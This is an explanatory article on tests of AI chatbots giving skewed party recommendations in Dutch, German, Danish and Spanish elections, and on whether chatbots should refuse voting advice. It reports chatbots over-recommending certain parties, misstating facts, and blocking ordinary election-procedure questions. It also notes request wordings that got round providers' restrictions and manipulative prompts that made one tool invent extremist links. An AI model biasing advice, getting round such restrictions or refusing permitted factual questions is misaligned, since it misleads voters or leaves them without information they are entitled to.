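Alternatively, the chatbots may have given too much weight to a few issues. Both the PVV and JA21 are known for wanting much less immigration. If the chatbots gave the most weight to a right-wing profile's answers about immigration, they would tend to name those two parties rather than the VVD or the CDA. This is also only a guess, but it explains the JA21 recommendations better than prominence does.

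The AP could have separated these causes by varying the test. If it had replaced the party names with letters and supplied each party's positions, the parties' prominence could not have affected the answers. It could also have asked the chatbots for each party's position on every statement, to see whether they lacked the facts or had them and matched them badly to the profiles. Removing the immigration statements from some profiles would have tested the effect of that issue.

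If chatbots lack information about the parties' positions, giving them the election programmes should help. Wahl.Chat, a German chatbot launched before the February 2025 federal election, uses this approach. Michel Schimpf, who led the project, told Euronews that it relies on party manifestos and tells users when it can't find a party's answer. The programmes would help less if a chatbot already has the right positions but gives too much weight to a few of them.

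The differences between the chatbots also suggest that how language models work is only part of the explanation. If each chatbot answered the same number of profiles, the three that stayed below 80% must have sent an average of a little under half to the two parties. That is still far too high, but the gap shows that the choice of model, its instructions or its use of web search made a considerable difference.

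### What the test can't show

Real users seldom give a chatbot a full set of answers to a voting aid's statements. Someone might type that rents are too high and that there should be less immigration, then ask which party to choose. With so little information, a chatbot may fall back on well-known parties even more often than it did in the test. It may also ask follow-up questions and suggest a better match. The AP's figures therefore don't measure how good the advice is in ordinary conversations.

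Because the test used equal numbers of profiles for each party, its overall error rate also differs from what an electorate would experience. Far more people support the PVV than the SGP, so a chatbot that always recommends the PVV would be right more often among real voters than in the test. As a rough illustration, suppose that 31% of users belonged with one of the two leading parties, in line with their share of seats, and that the chatbots misdirected half of everyone else to those parties. About a third of all users would then wrongly get one of the two as their first match, which is lower than the test's 43% or more but still a very poor result for a voting aid.

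The test also covers only the products available in 2025. Companies replace their models several times a year and can change a chatbot's instructions overnight, so the AP's percentages don't describe today's versions. However, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) found skewed advice in a later test with German parties.

The AP did not measure whether anyone followed the advice. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary in *Nature*, reports that conversations with AI can sway people's political views, but arguing about policy with a chatbot is different from reading a list of three parties. Even a small effect could matter in a close election. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, put turnout at 78.3% of 13.6 million registered voters, or about 10.6 million people. The number who changed their vote because of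 a chatbot is unknown, but if one in a hundred had done so, about 106,000 votes would have moved, enough for more than one seat.

### Voting aids also depend on design choices

The AP judged the chatbots against StemWijzer and Kieskompas, whose own results depend on their makers' design choices. *Hidden Distances* (2026) examines one of these choices, the spacing of the answer scale. Suppose a voter answers "agree" to two statements. Party A answers "completely agree" to both, while party B answers "agree" to one and "neutral" to the other. If each step on the scale counts as one point, party B is closer to the voter, at a distance of 1 point compared with 2 for party A. But "agree" and "completely agree" are on the same side of the question, so the makers might reasonably count the step between them as only a quarter of a point. Party A is then closer, at half a point compared with 1 for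 party B.

*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research with data from Smartvote, a Swiss voting aid. Small changes to the questions, the weights or how similarity is calculated could substantially alter its recommendations. Candidates could also influence the results by changing how they reported their positions.

This objection does little to weaken the AP's main finding, though it is a fair reason not to treat a voting aid's top match as the one correct answer. If a profile gives exactly the same answers as the CDA, its distance from the CDA is zero however the makers space the scale or weight the statements, and another party can at most tie with the CDA. The chatbots almost never put the CDA first for such profiles, and the scoring rule can't explain that.

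The objection is stronger for profiles that match a party only approximately. A different rule might reasonably put a party with similar positions first, so some of the chatbots' apparent errors might be defensible. But such cases should move profiles in many directions, with the VVD gaining some and losing others. They would be unlikely to send half of the profiles from thirteen parties to the same two.

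The AP responds that people can at least inspect a voting aid. The Smartvote research supports this, since researchers could trace changes in the advice to particular design choices. Outsiders can measure a chatbot's skew by collecting thousands of answers, as the AP did, but they can't trace it to a cause in the same way. This makes voting aids a more defensible benchmark, as long as nobody mistakes them for a neutral measure of what a voter should want.

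### The call to block voting advice

Van der Burgt said chatbots already tell users that they are not allowed to help with improvised weapons or questions about mental health, and he wanted them to respond the same way to requests for voting advice.

In February 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted that providers' existing safeguards often failed, but it gave no failure rate and did not say whose were weakest. Ahead of the Dutch municipal elections that March, it warned voters not to rely on chatbots for local elections either. Local politics may well be harder for chatbots, because many municipalities have parties that exist nowhere else and there is little information about them online.

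Al Jazeera, DutchNews.nl, and Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien did not quote any of the companies behind the four chatbots (OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral) responding to the findings.

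## Do later tests find the same bias, and should chatbots refuse to advise?

Later tests also find that chatbots recommend some parties too often, but the favoured parties vary with the country, the chatbot and the way researchers ask. In a German test, Google's Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to too many voters. In a Spanish one, AI assistants named the Socialists most often, though most of the assistants avoided choosing a party at all. Avoiding a choice is close to what the AP had asked for. It is a sensible response to "Which party should I vote for?", but chatbots do harm when they also avoid questions with factual answers.

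### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

The most detailed follow-up is by Atkinson and Saproza, two political scientists at LUISS University in Rome. They used a national survey of people who had voted in Germany's February 2025 election. Respondents had chosen a position from 1 to 11 on each of three issues (taxes versus social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth) and rated each issue's importance to them from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these numbers to Gemini 3 Flash in files covering about 20 people each and told it to name the party each person should vote for.

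As a yardstick, they took the parties' positions from a 2024 survey of political experts and calculated how well each party fitted each voter:

$$C_j = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i \, |x_i - z_{ij}|$$

Here *x* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z* is the position of party *j*, and *w* is the importance the voter gives the issue. A party that agrees with the voter on everything scores 0, and disagreement lowers the score.

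Suppose a voter chooses 6 on taxes, 9 on immigration (where 11 means the tightest restrictions) and 7 on climate, with importance ratings of 2, 5 and 3. Party A is at 8 on all three issues, so its score is −(2×2 + 5×1 + 3×1) = −12. Party B is at 8, 11 and 10, so its score is −(2×2 + 5×2 + 3×3) = −23. Party A is the better match, although party B wants tighter immigration limits. If the voter had chosen B at the election and Gemini recommended A, the recommended party would score 11 points higher than the one she voted for.

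Gemini picked the same party as this calculation for just under 70% of respondents. For just over half, it named a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. Just over a third had already voted for the party it named, and for about 12% it named a party further from their views. The average gain was 7.84 points, equivalent to a party being about one and a half points closer on an issue of the highest importance.

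Gemini's improvement on people's actual votes is less impressive than it sounds, because the score counts only the three issues Gemini was given. Someone who voted for the Social Democrats (SPD) because of their pension policy may therefore appear to have chosen badly. Anyone who just applied the formula would have matched or improved on every actual vote. Matching the expert-based calculation is a harder test, and Gemini failed it for almost a third of respondents, even though it had only seven parties to choose from.

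The errors also favoured one party. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of respondents instead of the 19% that the calculation produced, a difference of roughly 600 people. It recommended Die Linke, a left-wing party, to under 2% instead of 5%, and hardly ever recommended BSW, which combines left-wing economics with opposition to immigration.

Most mistakes kept voters in the correct political camp, as in the AP's test. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the calculation had matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, while Gemini recommended the SPD to most of Die Linke's expected voters. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that heavy media coverage may have made the AfD more prominent in Gemini's training data, or that Gemini places the parties differently from the experts. Gemini may also recommend the party with the strongest position on the voter's side, which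 would be party B in the example. This would help explain why it also recommended the AfD to many of BSW's expected voters, but the study can't separate these causes.

When the researchers repeated the test, 85% of respondents got the same party as before, and each party's overall share barely changed. Chance therefore affects what an individual is told, but the tilt towards the AfD remains.

The study covers one chatbot and three issues, and few people describe their politics to a chatbot in numbers. Atkinson and Saproza write that they gave Gemini only preferences and priorities, but they list the party each person had voted for among the columns they kept when preparing the data for upload. If Gemini had access to that column, the results may overstate how well it performed.

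### A Danish test with voter profiles

A Danish experiment came closer to the AP's design. In February and March 2026, a team led by Stephanie Brandl built fictitious voters from parliamentary candidates' answers to a voting aid and asked several language models to recommend parties to these voters. *Researchers* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's summary of the work, reports that the models named the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

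The models in the Danish test also favoured some parties over others, but one of those parties was centrist, unlike in the Dutch test, where the models favoured one party on the left and one on the right. The Danish result also suggests that prominence doesn't fully explain the bias. Venstre is one of Denmark's oldest and best-known parties, so models that simply favoured well-known parties should have recommended it often, but they did not.

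### Six assistants before the Spanish election

In Spain, researchers from the Open University of Catalonia (UOC) and the firm Science4Insights asked chatbots about voters' main concerns instead of building profiles. They wrote 61 questions, such as which party someone should vote for if housing is their main worry, and asked every assistant each one in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* describes the first round of 1,220 queries to five assistants in January 2026. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports the team's later round of 1,464 queries to six assistants before the general election of 29 November.

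In the second round, only 10.2% of answers recommended a party outright. Another 7.7% came close by ranking options according to the user's priorities. The remaining 82.2% made no recommendation, but many of these answers described the parties without favouring any, rather than refusing to answer.

| Assistant | Outright recommendations, January | Outright recommendations, November |
|---|---|---|
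| ChatGPT | 43.2% | 14.3% |
| Grok | 35.8% | 40.6% |
| Gemini | Under 10% | Under 1% |
| Copilot and Perplexity | Under 10% | Not tested |
| Claude | Not tested | Under 1% |
| Google AI Mode and AI Overviews | Not tested | Under 3% |

Víctor Gil, one of the researchers, thinks providers want to avoid accusations of manipulation. The European Commission also brought ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act between the two rounds, but nothing shows that this caused the drop.

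The Socialists received 23.6% of the recommendations in November, ahead of the left-wing Sumar with 16.1%, the conservative People's Party (PP) with 15.7% and the hard-right Vox with 10.4%. These shares mostly reflect Grok's answers. Although each assistant answered 244 queries, Grok produced about 99 of the 149 answers that recommended a party, and ChatGPT about 35. In January, ChatGPT had made more recommendations than Grok. It favoured the Socialists much more strongly, whereas Grok named them and the PP about equally often. Part of the apparent shift to the right between the rounds therefore comes from ChatGPT recommending parties less often, although Ferran Lalueza, another of the researchers, says Grok's larger share of the recommendations does not explain all of it.

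Other reports from the same campaign differ on which party assistants favoured. Carbonell (2026), in *La IA vira cap a la dreta*, wrote on 24 November that assistants tended to favour the PP when they recommended a party. El Salto's *Querida inteligencia artificial, ¿a quién voto?* (2026) covered a test with synthetic voter profiles, in which assistants differed in which parties they named and whether they gave advice.

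### Why the direction of the bias differs

A user who asks which party handles immigration best hasn't said whether they want more immigration or less. To answer, a chatbot has to supply its own standard of "best" or take one from its sources, which in the January round were most often Wikipedia and the newspaper El País. Any political lean in the model or its sources can then affect which party it picks. The question also has no correct answer to compare that pick with, so the Socialists' lead in Spain doesn't show how many users got bad advice.

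When a researcher supplies the voter's opinions, the chatbot needs to know where the parties stand and how to weigh the differences, so a model with left-wing opinions can still recommend a right-wing party too often. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for its own view on the 38 statements in Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. Its answers agreed with Die Linke's about 81% of the time and with the AfD's about 27%. Gemini's advice to German voters erred in the opposite direction. Those two studies used different models, but the Danish team found a similar mismatch within one project. The models' own answers were closest to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative, but the models recommended other parties too often.

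Counting how often a chatbot mentions each party can give a different result. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) sent neutral queries to four search engines, ChatGPT and Copilot from five EU countries before the 2024 European Parliament election. Google's results overrepresented the radical right by 30 percentage points compared with the polls. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls and past election results suggested, but about as much as the news media did. Both chatbots mentioned the Greens more than expected.

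These figures measure how often chatbots mention a party, so an answer that warns against a party counts the same as one that praises it. In the first Spanish round, for example, Vox appeared frequently in the answers but never received more than 6% of the recommendations. The European part of the study behind these figures also had only 128 chatbot answers.

Even the political leaning of a model's own answers depends on the test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire from the Swiss voting aid Smartvote, and their answers matched left-wing parties most closely. He then asked leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Eight gave enough answers to analyse, and most of those now matched centrist and centre-right parties best.

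One reason may be that a referendum asks about a specific change in the law, with costs attached, and left-wing parties support such changes more often. Grok voted yes only three times in 48, and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at nearly the same rate. A model that tends to reject change will look more right-wing in this test even if it doesn't favour right-wing policies. The comparison is imperfect because Smartvote offers four possible answers and a referendum only two. The models may also have memorised some of the results, which could explain why GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 98% of the time.

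### What providers have said and what their chatbots do

Before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly" (quoted in Atkinson and Saproza). In January 2026, ChatGPT still recommended a party in 43% of its answers to Spanish questions. The statement concerned an American election, so these answers did not necessarily contradict it, but voters elsewhere could not have relied on it.

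The wording of a request can also get around a provider's restrictions. Google's products almost never named a party in the Spanish test, but Gemini named one for all 6,022 Germans when told to reply with only a party name. In Barmettler's study, a larger Gemini model refused to vote on 98% of referendums when given a short summary in German, but on only 13% when given the full official text. Grok, by contrast, refused more often when the text was longer.

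### The case for refusing

The AP's comparison with requests for help with weapons is weak. Few people have a good reason to ask how to build a weapon, but it is legitimate to want help with a vote. Newspapers and friends often recommend parties.

A better argument is that users can't check the advice. A newspaper's readers usually know its politics and can discount its endorsement. Someone who gets a party name from Gemini has no similar way to know that it names the AfD too often.

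*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), an audit of chatbots' election safeguards, found that Gemini answered only 2% of the prompts, while ChatGPT answered most election questions and wrongly claimed that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory. Factual mistakes like this are one reason the researchers prefer strict and consistent blocking unless providers find other safeguards that work.

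### The case against a blanket refusal

Blocking 98% of election questions prevents errors, but it also stops people from finding out when to vote or who is standing. AlgorithmWatch saw the same problem in 2024, when Copilot blocked most questions about election procedures. Refusals can also affect some voters more than others. Damião and colleagues found that refusal rates varied substantially between countries, and Barmettler warns that speakers of minority languages may get different access to answers.

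The German study also gives a reason to let chatbots recommend parties. The predicted gain from following Gemini's advice was 43% larger for voters with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. Traditional voting aids mainly attract young, educated people who already follow politics. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germans used Wahl-O-Mat 14.8 million times before the 2024 European election. That equals about 37% of the number of people who voted, if nobody used it twice. Chatbots that people already have on their phones could reach many of those who don't use voting aids.

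This is a good reason to help these voters, but a weaker reason to let a chatbot choose for them. The gains are hypothetical, because no respondent asked Gemini for advice or followed it. They also come from matching people with parties on three issues, and the published formula does this better. Voters who know little about the parties are also the least likely to notice a bad match.

The most reasonable rule is for chatbots to decline to pick a party but still answer questions about voting procedures, candidates and what each party proposes. The line between the two is not always clear. In the November test, about 20% of ChatGPT's answers suggested several parties according to the user's priorities. If a user has said that housing matters most, an answer that names one party for housing and another for taxes effectively recommends the first. Cristina Aced, who co-wrote the Spanish study,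 points out that such an answer can still guide a decision. Providers would need to treat it as advice and have the chatbot give every relevant party's position on housing instead.

### Chatbots that answer from party manifestos

That approach only works if the chatbot describes the parties correctly. Germany's Wahl.Chat searches the manifestos for relevant passages, gives them to a language model and links to them in its answer. Dormuth and colleagues asked it where five parties stood on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements and compared its answers with the positions the parties had submitted.

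Wahl.Chat's answer differed from the party's position in 25% of cases. Most of these differences were between a neutral position and a clear one, and some may be defensible, since a manifesto can be vague on a point that the party later answers with a plain yes. But in 5.5% of cases, or about two statements per party, the chatbot gave the opposite of the party's position, which is enough to change which of two similar parties ranks higher.

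In one of these errors, Wahl.Chat found genuine passages in which the FDP praised climate-friendly technology and carbon trading, and wrongly inferred that the party might oppose letting people install heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels. The FDP had agreed that this should still be allowed. A user who followed the link could have noticed that the manifesto did not settle the question, a check that a general chatbot without citations does not offer.

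Access to manifestos does not guarantee accurate answers. A second German tool, Wahlweise, also retrieved passages from them, but its answers differed from the parties' positions more than half the time. Simple manipulative prompts made it invent links between parties and right-wing extremists.

### Chatbots that explain a voting aid

A chatbot can also leave the matching to a voting aid and only explain the statements. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop such a chatbot for Dutch elections, with answers written by researchers. It can't invent a party's position, but it can answer only questions its makers anticipated. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such chatbots improved people's political knowledge, especially among those who knew less to begin with.

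In their own study, 331 Germans talked to a freer chatbot, based on GPT-4o, before the 2024 European election. It answered open questions, discussed ten policy statements and then ranked the parties. Participants with less education were more likely to feel informed afterwards, but the study didn't test whether they had learned anything accurate. Only 39% of participants completed all ten statements. Zhu told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots could help to educate voters, but that people should ask them for information about parties, not for recommendations.

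Explanations remove one obstacle to using a voting aid, and the length of the questionnaire is another. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* describes adaptive questionnaires, which choose each question based on the user's previous answers and are meant to find a good match with fewer questions. Neither improvement helps people who never open a voting aid, but general chatbots could reach some of these people by linking to a voting aid whenever they decline to choose a party.
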